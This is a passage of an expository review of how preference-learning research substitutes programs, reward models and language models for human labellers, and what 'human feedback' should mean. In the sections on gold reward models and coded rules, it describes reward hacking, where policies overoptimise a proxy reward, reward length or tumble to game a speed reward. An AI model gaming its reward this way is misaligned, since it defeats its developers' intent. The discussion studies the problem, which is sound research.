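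People don't have fixed cut-offs between classes. Their standards can drift, and the participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study didn't all use the same number of classes. Comparisons became popular partly because they don't require a stable scale, so a simulation with fixed cut-offs removes the main reason for preferring comparisons.

Results with people differed in some ways from those with simulated labels. When one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using two to eight classes, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. For the other participants, White and colleagues used only two classes and gave each method 30 minutes instead of an equal number of answers. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and the ratings produced similar or better agents. This is good evidence for ratings, but it depends on how quickly people answer, which the simulation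 didn't measure because it treated ratings and comparisons as equally quick to give.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. All six depend on the true reward, but in very different ways.

| Feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts a segment's return into ten classes of equal width |
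| Comparison | Picks the segment with the higher return and drops close pairs |
| Demonstration | Takes behaviour from an expert agent trained on the true reward |
| Correction | Replaces a segment with an expert's, if the expert's return is higher |
| Description | Groups similar situations and actions, and reports the group's average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average reward |

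The two descriptive types generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best on the Swimmer robot. But each simulated description gives the learner a typical situation and action with a reward averaged over similar ones, which makes it almost a row from a table of the reward function. The experiments used 10,000 of these descriptions. A person watching a robot could say that leaning forward is usually bad, but not that a particular combination of joint angles and torques is worth 0.37 on average. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that rewards are easier to learn from approximate reward values than from comparisons, but it gives little reason to think people should write descriptions.

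Metz and colleagues also tested noisy feedback. For consistency, they used one setting to scale the noise in all feedback types. But people may compare clips quite accurately and still give erratic ratings, so equal noise settings need not correspond to equal human effort or skill. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with people to find realistic values. Until those values are known, the ranking of feedback types depends partly on how accurate the researchers made each simulated type.

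### Task scores in place of human choices

Several of these problems occur together in a comparison involving ICPL, a method from Yu and colleagues. A large language model reads a description of the task and the environment's code, then writes six reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. The model then uses these choices and records from training to write six new reward functions. This continues for five rounds.

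In the simulated experiments, a program chose the agents with the highest and lowest task scores. The paper calls these choices proxy human preferences. Finding the best of six videos takes 5 comparisons, and finding the worst of the rest takes 4. Yu and colleagues count these 9 comparisons five times and add 4 for choosing among the five winners at the end, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49.

The baselines were PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, a version of PEBBLE that also uses unlabelled clips. They learned from oracle labels for pairs of clips, computed from dense rewards, with budgets from 49 to 15,000 labels. Yu and colleagues graded every method by the sparse task score, which they had also used to make ICPL's choices. This favours ICPL in principle, but they found similar results when they labelled the baselines' clips with the sparse rewards.

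Two other differences are larger. ICPL starts with a language model's knowledge of robots and reward design, while the baselines start with an untrained reward model. ICPL also gets many more attempts. Its published score is the best of 150 agents, 30 from each of five experiments, while a baseline's score is the best of five. If all the agents' scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 5 would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 150 about 2.6.

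Yu and colleagues ran a useful control in which the model wrote the same number of reward functions without any feedback. The table compares this control with the other results on the five tasks that volunteers also taught. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

| Task | Best baseline, 15,000 oracle labels | Language model, no feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, human choices |
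|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The language model beat the best baseline on all five tasks before it received any preferences. On AllegroHand, simulated choices added about 1 point to a lead of more than 23. Yu and colleagues report that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the baselines, which is correct as a count. But on a task like AllegroHand, most of that saving comes from the model's prior knowledge and the extra attempts, so the ratio is a poor measure of how efficiently ICPL learns from preferences.

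The control also changes how the human results look. In the journal version, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) call them consistent with the simulated ones. The final scores are close, but the gains over no feedback differ more. Human choices achieved all of the simulated gain on Quadcopter, but only about two thirds of it on Ant, a third on ShadowHand, a fifth on AllegroHand and a tenth on Humanoid. These fractions are rough because the scores vary a lot between runs.

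The differences between the human and simulated results also can't be attributed to the label source alone, because the simulated experiments used GPT-4 and the human ones used GPT-4o. If the newer model wrote better reward functions, that would have hidden some of the drop in performance from using human choices. Yu and colleagues report no human-label results for PEBBLE or the other baselines, so the study can't show how the methods would rank if all of them were trained on human labels.

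The most informative test with people had no task score. Volunteers taught a simulated humanoid to jump like a person. Robots commonly lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy a simple measure of leaving the ground. In the first round, one volunteer passed over such a robot and chose one whose movements looked like an attempt to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the last rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its body before jumping. The volunteer had chosen the more promising behaviour over the more successful one, much as people did in the delivery-van game.

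Yu and colleagues asked 20 new volunteers to choose between this robot and the best one produced without feedback. Seventeen preferred the ICPL robot. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if viewers had no preference. But each method was represented by a single video, so the vote is strong evidence that people preferred that particular jump and much weaker evidence that ICPL would usually produce a better one.

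### Testing every method with every label source

To separate the effects, researchers have to test every method with every label source, as in the four cells of the invented example. Every cell should have the same tasks, label budget, number of runs and amount of tuning, and the tuning should use runs that don't count towards the final result. Besides computing the usual score, researchers should have the agents judged by viewers who don't know how they were trained. The experiments by Muslimani and Taylor and by Kharyal and colleagues come closest, since both tested two methods with labels from people and from programs.

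The interaction takes more data to measure than a simple lead, because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15, and each cell has ten runs. The standard errors are

one average: 15 / √10 ≈ 4.7

lead of one method: √2 × 4.7 ≈ 6.7

interaction: 2 × 4.7 ≈ 9.5

The invented interaction of 20 points would be just over two standard errors, which is barely convincing. B's 10-point lead would be only one and a half standard errors, so even this experiment would leave some doubt about which method is better with human labels.

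Comparing methods using human labels would also take a lot of labelling. When clips are chosen during training, each agent needs labels for its own behaviour, so the methods can't share them. Two methods with ten runs each and 1,000 comparisons per run need 20,000 human answers. At the 8.7 comparisons a minute that White and colleagues measured, this takes 38 hours for one task. Halving the standard errors requires four times as many runs, or about 150 hours. ICPL needs far fewer answers, but its volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained.

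Offline training takes much less labelling time because every method can use the same labels. A person can compare 500 recorded pairs in about an hour, and ten people could each label the full set in less than ten hours combined. It is important to have several labellers because ten training runs on one person's answers show how much training varies but not how much people differ. However, in offline training nobody labels the agent's own behaviour as it improves.

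## Preferences from learned reward models and language models

Preference learning works much the same way for language models as for robots. The agent is the language model, and a segment is its whole response to a prompt. The teacher picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The difference between partial return and regret mostly disappears, because both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end.

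The simulated teacher changes more. A robot simulator comes with a formula for forward speed, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an explanation is, so the simulated teacher is usually a trained model. This weakens the objection that simulation brings back a handcrafted reward. Human judgement still shapes the labels, but at different points.

| Stand-in | What people supply | How it compares two responses |
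|---|---|---|
| Coded rule or answer checker | The rule, and often a correct answer | Applies the rule to each response |
| Classifier | Labels made for another purpose, such as review scores | Scores each response |
| Reward model | Comparisons of earlier responses | Scores each response |
| Prompted language model | Written instructions, sometimes with examples | Reads both and picks one |

### Coded rules and answer checkers

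Researchers could score translations and summaries with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) lists several earlier systems that trained on such scores. One of them, by Nguyen and colleagues in 2017, added simulated human errors to BLEU scores, four years before B-Pref did something similar with robot rewards.

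Formulas such as ROUGE can rank summaries very differently from human readers. Ziegler and colleagues trained two kinds of summarizer with 60,000 human labels. One started from a plain pretrained model and the other from a model that had already learned from reference summaries. The second kind had the higher average ROUGE score, but labellers preferred the first on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. The labellers may also have been wrong, because the first kind mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

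An answer checker is a coded rule for tasks with a definite result. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs a piece of code against tests. To turn its verdicts into preferences, a developer can sample several responses to each problem and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. If c of n responses are correct, this gives

number of pairs = c × (n − c)

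A problem with eight responses yields 16 pairs if four are correct, 7 if one is correct, and none if all are correct or all are wrong.

The developer could also reward the language model directly, with 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The pairs add no information to these scores, but training on them works differently. Unless the developer reweights the pairs, the problem with four correct responses counts more than twice as much as the problem with one, whereas direct training counts every response once. Using pairs also changes the gap between the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response's reward is higher by 1, it is preferred with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−1)], or about 73%. In these pairs the correct response is always preferred, so a reward model fitted to them will keep widening the gap.

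A learned reward model can also score responses to problems that have no answer key. But if the correct responses in the sample tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length instead of correctness, much as the reward model for the Feeding robot learned to reward a smaller signed distance. Direct training avoids this error because the checker examines every new response.

People supply the answer key and decide that only the final answer counts. A teacher might prefer a sound argument with a mistake in its last line to a lucky correct guess, but the checker always ranks the guess higher. The labels are oracle labels, computed from a handcrafted reward. This matters less for arithmetic than for a walking robot, because a correct final answer is most of what the user wants from arithmetic.

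### A review classifier as the labeller

A classifier learns its standard from examples, so nobody has to write a rule. Ziegler and colleagues used one to test their method before they paid for human labels. The task was to continue an excerpt from a book in a positive tone. They trained a small network on Amazon reviews to estimate the probability p that a review is positive, and defined the reward as the log odds:

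reward = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The reward is 2.2 for a text that the classifier rates 90% likely to be positive, and 4.6 for one it rates 99% likely. The mock labeller always chose the continuation with the highest reward. After training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the language model produced text that scored nearly as high as text from a model trained directly on the classifier's score. Training also penalised the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, because optimising the score without this penalty would have produced incoherent text.

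Human labellers then chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. A model trained with only 5,000 of these choices beat one trained with the review classifier in 77% of contexts, as judged by a majority of three labellers. The labels were quite noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers' choices only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The classifier probably fell short because a positive product review isn't much like a happy turn in a story. The mock experiment could not reveal this, because the same classifier supplied the labels and graded the result. The comparison judged by people has the opposite bias, because the judges came from the same labelling company as the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a model can score well by exploiting the labellers' habits. Even so, 77% is a large margin for a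 model trained on such noisy labels.

### Gold reward models

A reward model fitted to comparisons of responses is a closer substitute, because people have judged the kind of text it will score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one to replace people entirely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how far a language model can optimise an imperfect reward before its responses get worse, which takes far more labels than they could afford to buy.

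Their substitute was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

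One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The researchers measure how far this moves the output from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of KL, the gain in gold score follows

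gain = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast the gain grows at first and β how fast the proxy's errors eat it up. Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. By d = 5 it is back to zero, although the proxy may still report progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the second d becomes ln d, and the gold score again rises before it falls.

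Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the proxies did little better than guessing. These results are among the most precise in the study of reward hacking, and they depend on a judge that can score any number of responses consistently.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, however. Gao and colleagues distinguish errors where the proxy fails to match its labels from errors where the labels fail to match what people want, and their experiment measures only the first kind. If the gold model overrates answers that are long and confident but wrong, a language model that learns to write them will appear to improve, as the tumbling robot did.

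The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, GPT-3, so they may make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to real labels. Using such similar models for both roles is a milder form of the inverse crime. The curves are good evidence that overoptimisation follows a regular pattern, but weaker evidence about when it would start with human labels.

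### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also skip the scoring model and ask a language model which of two responses is better. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm* as a cheap way to test methods that learn from human feedback. They made 13 simulated annotators by combining several language models with different prompts, examples and formats, and then reversed 25% of the resulting labels at random.

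Crowdworkers cost about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. The paper puts the simulated ones at $6 in one passage and $12 in another, or 50 and 25 times cheaper. Without the random reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. The reversals should lower the pool's figure to about

0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5%

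Dubois and colleagues added noise to the simulated labels because a consistent judge made training look too easy. The labels already matched people well, and one GPT-4 prompt reached 68% agreement by itself. With human labels, the win rate first rose and then fell as the language model optimised its learned reward. The noisy pool reproduced this decline, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not. A developer who relied on that prompt would have concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, when human labels showed the reverse.

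They also measured how often a held-out label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt. For the pool, it was 0.26 without random reversals and 0.43 with them, so the human rate falls between the two. This partly answers Lindner and El-Assady's objection to B-Pref, because they checked the amount of noise and its effect on training against real labels. But the added errors are still random reversals, like those of B-Pref's Mistake teacher.

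Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, also takes labels from a language model that compares responses against written principles. But it aims to make the assistant more helpful and less harmful, whether or not a crowd would have given the same labels. Dubois and colleagues point out that it therefore adds no noise. Researchers usually call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

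The difference in purpose affects what counts as a mistake. A simulated crowd is a prediction of what real people would prefer, so anyone can check it by asking a crowd. A model that applies written principles may depart from the crowd because the people who wrote the principles wanted something else. A better check for this model is to show those people a sample of its choices and ask whether it applied the principles as they meant them.

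### Human and model labels side by side

Dubois and colleagues trained several methods on 10,000 pairs labeled by humans and on 10,000 labeled by the noisy pool. Each method started from LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, after it had been trained on 10,000 example responses. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

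| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (trains on its own best-of-n responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME (trains on the preferred response in each pair) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulation and human results. This is less impressive than it sounds because the eleven systems compared include an untuned LLaMA and finished models such as GPT-4, which are easy to tell apart. Among only the models the researchers trained, the correlation is 0.94. Two of these learned only from example responses, without preference labels, so just four methods test whether the label source changes the ranking.

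Those four methods finished in the same order in simulation and with human labels. Two random orders of four methods would match one time in 24, so this is decent evidence for using the simulator to choose a method. But some of the gaps are small. PPO's lead over best-of-1,024 in simulation was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. The researchers also dropped two other methods that had done badly during development, so their performance with human labels is unknown.

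The two columns differ in their judges as well as their training labels, and the judges alone can make a large difference. ChatGPT, which was not retrained for either column, won 61.4% of its comparisons with simulated judges and 52.9% with human judges.

A smaller experiment removed this problem by asking people to judge every model. It used PPO with three sources of labels.

| Labels used for training | Win rate according to people |
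|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy pool of simulated annotators | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

The walker study lacked this kind of test. Training on human labels improved the starting model by 11 points, and training on GPT-4's labels improved it by 6, a little over half as much. The noisy pool imitated people best for choosing between methods, but training on it did not improve the model. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between simulating people faithfully and providing useful training labels.

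They don't explain why training on people's labels, which also varied a lot, was so much more effective than training on the noisy pool's labels. Perhaps people disagree mainly about close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, while random reversals also produce wrong labels for obvious pairs.

The judges came from the same small group of crowdworkers who supplied the human labels, which probably favoured the model trained on those labels. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators also both preferred longer responses. Picking the best of 16 responses raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Agreement between people and language models may therefore partly reflect this shared bias, and more agreement would not make the labels better.

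The 2023 experiment covers single questions answered by a small model. The judges were language models much more capable than the one being trained. Dubois and colleagues note that a laboratory training a state-of-the-art model has no stronger model to use as a judge, so the GPT-4 result provides little evidence about that case.

### Code written by language models

In PrefCLM, the robot-training system from Wang and colleagues, each of ten GPT-4o agents receives a description of the task and an outline of the simulator's code, then writes a program that scores a whole segment. These programs produce all the labels, and the language models never receive the clips.

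The system combines their scores with a method called Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows each program to be partly undecided. It first rescales a program's scores for segments A and B into shares a and b that add up to 1. With the researchers' setting of 0.3 for the greatest possible indecision, the program's belief is divided as follows:

undecided = 0.3 × (1 − |a − b|)

belief in A = a × (1 − undecided)

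belief in B = b × (1 − undecided)

Suppose one program gives A 90% of its score and two others each give it 45%. A majority vote would choose B by two to one. The combination rule multiplies compatible beliefs, discards contradictory ones and rescales the rest, which gives about 0.82 for A and 0.17 for B. One program with a strong preference can therefore override two with weak preferences. This worked better than majority voting in the researchers' tests, but it also lets one program's mistake strongly affect the result if that program's preference is strong.

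Wang and colleagues object that ordinary simulated teachers reintroduce reward engineering, but the code for the two-legged walker suggests that their own system largely does the same, with a language model writing the reward. The benchmark's reward combines the robot's height, how upright it is and how fast it moves. The generated programs that the paper prints use the same three quantities, and take the desired height and speed from the benchmark. They add terms such as smoothness and low effort, with weights that the language model chose. One program also subtracts 100 points if the robot has fallen by the end. The terms and weights are all fixed before the first clip arrives, as in any handcrafted formula.

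The programs score the whole clip, so they can reward steady progress or a smooth gait, which a sum of separate step rewards may miss. The preference step is then useful because the learned reward model turns a judgement of the whole clip into a reward for each step. The system can also use human judgement after the agents write the programs. In one version, an expert compares 15 pairs, and the system keeps only programs whose answers are similar enough to the expert's. In another, people watch the robot and comment in ordinary language, and the agents rewrite their code.

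With five runs per task, PrefCLM did about as well as the scripted teacher on most tasks, and better at pressing a button and unlocking a door. It didn't beat the scripted teacher at locomotion, but its simulated Cheetah ran on both legs, while the one trained with the benchmark's formula hopped on its back leg. The scores don't reflect this difference because the reward used to calculate them didn't include how natural the gait was.

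Ten people also commented on a robot arm's behaviour three times during training, then let it feed them with a spoon. They were more satisfied with the resulting policy than with the original policy or a version that used a single language model. Wang and colleagues take the improvement over the original policy as evidence against fixed reward functions. But the original policy had received no further training, and no group of participants labelled pairs of clips. The study shows that spoken comments can help personalise a robot, but it does not show whether generated code can replace people's comparisons.

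### An "oracle" in 2026

The word "oracle" has shifted from meaning a formula to meaning a learned model. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) describes an online RLHF algorithm that reduces the use of expensive oracle feedback. Its oracle is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model that always gives the same response the same score. No person labels anything during training, and how far the scores reflect human judgement depends on the data Skywork was trained on.

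For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and an ensemble of 20 small reward models votes on the best one. If p is the share of votes for each response, their disagreement is the vote entropy:

disagreement = −Σ p ln p

The disagreement score is zero when all 20 members of the ensemble agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two responses. The oracle labels the prompts with high disagreement, and the ensemble labels the rest. Singhal and colleagues call only the ensemble's labels synthetic, although the oracle's labels also come from a program. Of 6,381 ensemble labels checked, 76% matched what the oracle would have chosen.

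With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, AERO used about 27,000 oracle labels per run, compared with 64,000 for a simpler method that sends every pair to the oracle. AERO also needed about 30 more hours of GPU time per run. At the crowdworker price in AlpacaFarm, 37,000 fewer labels would save about $11,000, which would easily justify the extra computing. But when the oracle is another program, the labels are cheap, and the experiment only simulates that saving.

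Skywork also produces the main scores, so AERO is evaluated by the same model used to train it. Singhal and colleagues recognise the problem and add tests with other judges, all of them language models. For a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, these tests gave conflicting evidence on whether training helped much. AERO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 29.7% to 44.4%, but the style-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard only went from 17.0% to 17.2%, well within the margin of error.

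Singhal and colleagues leave noisy and real human feedback to future work. Noise could greatly affect this algorithm, because it sends the oracle the prompts on which its reward models disagree. If people find the same comparisons hard, the most expensive labels would also be the least reliable.

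## When a method stops being a human-feedback method

Singhal and colleagues present AERO as an algorithm for online RLHF, but no person labelled anything during training. Whether the term "human feedback" fits depends on whether it describes an algorithm, an experiment or a deployed system.

An algorithm, such as PEBBLE, is a procedure that can be run with labels from a person or a program. An experiment is one use of an algorithm with a particular label source. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with simulated teachers, and Metcalf and colleagues ran a version of it with a crowd. A deployed system is the trained robot or chatbot that people use. It may have been trained in several rounds with different label sources, and its users usually can't tell which ones.

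An algorithm designed to learn from human feedback can be tested without any. "PEBBLE learns from human feedback" fairly describes the algorithm's purpose, but it is false of PEBBLE's runs in B-Pref, where a program answered every preference query.

### Four definitions

There are at least four ways to decide whether something is a human-feedback method.

- By interface, it is one if it learns from comparisons of behaviour, whoever or whatever makes them.
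- By source, it is one if the labels that trained the agent came from people who judged the behaviour.
- By usability, it is one if someone could run all of it on a task that has no reward function, using answers that people are able to give.
- By validation, it is one if someone has trained agents with it on people's labels and shown that they learned the task.

Interface and usability are properties of an algorithm, while source is a property of an experiment or a deployed system. Validation also concerns the algorithm, but it depends on which experiments people have run with that algorithm.

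### Which definition researchers use

Kaufmann and colleagues' survey of RLHF, published in a journal in 2025, is a good place to look for the usual meaning of the term, because they had to decide which papers to cover. In the preprint, they limit the survey to approaches in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". This excludes work in which people's feedback supplements a reward function, for example by helping to shape it.

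The survey also limits its coverage to methods with a learned reward model, feedback given during training, and an agent that doesn't have to wait for each answer. It accepts that methods outside these limits can still be RLHF, such as training a policy directly on human feedback. But the feedback must come from humans under the survey's definition (the source definition), which covers approaches where human feedback defines the agent's objective.

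The mathematics in the same survey fits the interface definition. It assumes an "oracle (e.g., human labeler)" that answers queries, and the generic algorithm works the same way whoever the oracle is. (In the survey, the word covers any teacher, including an unreliable one.)

Kaufmann and colleagues also list B-Pref among the benchmarks for RLHF, but describe learning from an AI system's preferences as an "alternative approach to RLHF". Programs supply the labels in both cases, but the different names make sense if they depend on how the labels are meant to be used. B-Pref's programs stand in for people who are supposed to take over later, while in RLAIF the developer wants the model's own labels. But intentions are hard to check, and the same labels can serve both purposes, as GPT-4's did in AlpacaFarm.

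Other researchers rely on the method being usable by people. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) train agents with hints such as "more to the left". They describe the method as "designed for human feedback", but say that using people for all the experiments and repeat runs would be impractical. In simulation, a trained agent supplied the hints for a billiards game, and a path planner supplied them for a four-legged robot navigating to a goal. The researchers then trained a navigation policy with hints from people and ran it on a real robot, which gives some evidence that the method works with human feedback.

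CueLearner would fall outside the survey's scope even if people gave every hint. The agent also earns a reward for pocketing a ball or reaching the goal. That reward defines the task, and the hints only help the agent explore.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses the language of human feedback without any human labels. Its problem statement describes each label as "human-provided", but scripts produced every label in the experiments. Each of 30 scripted users has three weights that add up to 1, for qualities such as stability, direction and speed. A clip receives a score between 0 and 1 for each quality, and the script labels it good if the weighted average is above 0.5. Suppose that a clip scores 0.5 for stability, 0.9 for direction and 0.3 for speed. Two users with different weights then disagree:

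weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2: 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.54, so the clip is good

weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6: 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46, so the clip is bad

The researchers disclose this when describing their experiments, and leave real human preferences to future work. They say that scripted labels follow the practice of earlier studies. One study they cite is the walker experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, who warned that conclusions drawn from synthetic labels may not carry over to people.

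### Six hard cases

The definitions agree about a robot that learns a backflip from a person's choices. They disagree about less obvious cases.

| Case | Interface | Source | Usability | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm tested only with an oracle | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| An algorithm that needs exact return thresholds or unlimited labels | Yes | No | No | No |
| People shown the true return and told to apply it | Yes | No | No | No |
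| Contractors following a researcher's one-sentence goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the tasks tested |
| A reward model, fitted to human labels, that labels new behaviour | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes, once people have labelled enough | Not until people test the result |
| A language model that judges from written instructions | Yes | No | Yes, if it understands the task | Not until people test the result |

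The algorithm that needs return thresholds fails on usability because of what the learner requires, not how the simulated teacher works. The scripted users in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* have a threshold of 0.5, but the learner receives only the words "good" and "bad", which a person could supply. If the learner instead treated "good" as meaning that the clip's total reward was above 50, a person couldn't give that answer without seeing the total.

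Showing people the total doesn't solve the problem. Someone who reads 62 next to one clip and 58 next to the other, and follows an instruction to pick the higher number, is doing an oracle's job slowly and with occasional slips. This is why the source definition requires people to judge the behaviour. If it only required a person to press the key, an experimenter could turn any reward function into human feedback by hiring someone to copy its output. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people such numbers, but to study how they label, and without telling them to use the numbers.)

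The contractors in the 2017 experiments also worked towards a goal that somebody else had chosen, but a goal such as "make the robot run" leaves many questions open, and the contractors had to answer them by watching. In Enduro, they decided for themselves that getting closer to another car deserved credit. There is no sharp line between the two cases, because a researcher can keep adding rules until the labellers have nothing left to decide. Labels count as human judgement to the extent that the labellers decide things the instructions don't settle.

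The reward model is harder to classify. Ordinary RLHF also places a reward model between the person and the agent, so an indirect connection doesn't disqualify a method by itself. But people make the comparisons there, and the reward model only extends their judgements to other behaviour. When a gold reward model labels new pairs and a second reward model learns from those labels, the second model learns the first one's mistakes as if they were human preferences. Such labels derive from human feedback, but people didn't give them.

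### Reward-free for the learner

Almost anything passes the interface test, because a developer can build an oracle from any reward function. An oracle built from the speed reward that led the robot to tumble would satisfy the definition, even if nobody had looked at a clip. The definition also excludes CueLearner's hints, because they are not comparisons. If it were widened to include any answer a person could give, even more programs would qualify.

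*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) shows how much an interface claim can leave out. The researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on many related tasks. It then has to handle a new one from a few labelled examples, without further training. They call the approach reward-free, by which they mean that the model never observes numerical rewards.

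One of their tasks is DarkRoom, in which an agent looks for a hidden goal on a 10-by-10 grid. The transformer trains on 80 goal positions and is tested on 20 others. In one version of the method, a program compares two possible moves at every step, using their optimal advantages:

advantage = best expected total after the move − best expected total before choosing

The advantage is zero for the best move and negative for a worse one, so its size is the regret of a single step. The program samples its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the two advantages in place of total rewards.

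In a second task, a robot arm has to reach a point in space. The researchers had no formula for the optimal advantage here, so they trained a separate agent on the true reward for each goal until it stopped improving, then estimated the advantages from what it had learned. Earlier, less skilled versions of these agents produced the moves to compare.

The researchers defend their use of synthetic labels by arguing that the learner never accesses the reward, the advantages or the optimal policy, which they use only to create benchmark data under controlled conditions. They also point out that such labels are standard in this field.

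This is correct about the learner, and the experiment does test whether a transformer can adapt to new tasks from comparisons. But the labels carry more information than the reward function. If an oracle compares summed rewards, its labels show which behaviour earned more, and the learner still has to find out how to earn the most. Comparing optimal advantages requires already having the solution, and the label at each step reveals part of it. For the robot arm, somebody had to solve each training task with its reward before making the step-by-step labels.

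The researchers apply a stricter standard elsewhere in the same paper. They say one of their methods is not fully based on preferences because it learns from examples of optimal actions during pretraining, even though it never receives such examples at deployment. The same reasoning applies to labels computed from optimal advantages. "Reward-free" accurately describes what the learner receives, but not the whole process that produced the agent.

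### A chemistry method that declines the name

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more careful about the source of the feedback in *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*. Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that could produce it. Their model proposes a set of ingredients, and a second model, fixed during training, predicts what those ingredients would make. The first model earns one reward if the prediction matches the target molecule and another if its ingredients match the recipe on record, and it loses points for invalid output.

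Lan and colleagues say this is "not RLHF in the strict sense", because it requires neither human comparisons nor a reward model trained to reproduce them. They prefer the term "reinforcement learning from forward-model feedback".

Chemists did judge the new model's suggestions, but only after training, so their judgements couldn't have shaped what it learned. In a blind comparison on 131 molecules, they preferred its suggestions to those of an older system in 67.9% of cases. They also preferred them to the recorded recipes in 71.8%. These judgements are useful evidence because the model that supplied the training rewards also computed one of the main scores, which rose from 83.1% to 90.1%. The recorded recipes came from human work and did affect training, but nobody wrote them to judge this model's output, and if human-made data were enough, nearly all machine learning would count as human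 feedback.

The reason Lan and colleagues give could allow some learned judges. A reward model trained to reproduce human comparisons might qualify in their strict sense, but a chemistry model trained on recorded reactions does not.

The source definition fits this case well, but applied to algorithms, it makes PEBBLE a different method whenever a person replaces a program as the labeler, even though the code stays the same. Metcalf and colleagues would then have compared two methods, when their experiment was meant to keep the method fixed and change the labels. This is a good reason not to define algorithms by label source. The definition still works for experiments, because two runs with different teachers are different experiments.

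Mixtures of human and synthetic labels are a more lasting difficulty. Luu and colleagues started with 10 labels and expanded them to as many as 10,000. When the original 10 come from people, the method does use human feedback, but calling the result 10,000 human labels would be misleading. Any minimum share of human labels for a method to count as a human-feedback method would be arbitrary.

### Whether it could run without the reward

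Usability is closest to the reason for learning from preferences. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) explains that preference data is needed because human values are hard to capture in one reward function. An algorithm that can't run without such a function doesn't meet that need, however its inputs are arranged.

Reading a method's description is often enough to rule it out. In the step-by-step version of DarkRoom, the researchers collected 1,000 runs for each of 80 goals, with up to 100 labelled steps per run:

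80 × 1,000 × 100 = 8,000,000 labels

Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer, so this many answers would take 6,700 to 11,100 hours. The walker study, by far the largest collection of human answers for a control task described so far, gathered about 280,000. The researchers say that this version suits settings where a program can evaluate each decision with little computation. That is reasonable, but it means people no longer give the feedback.

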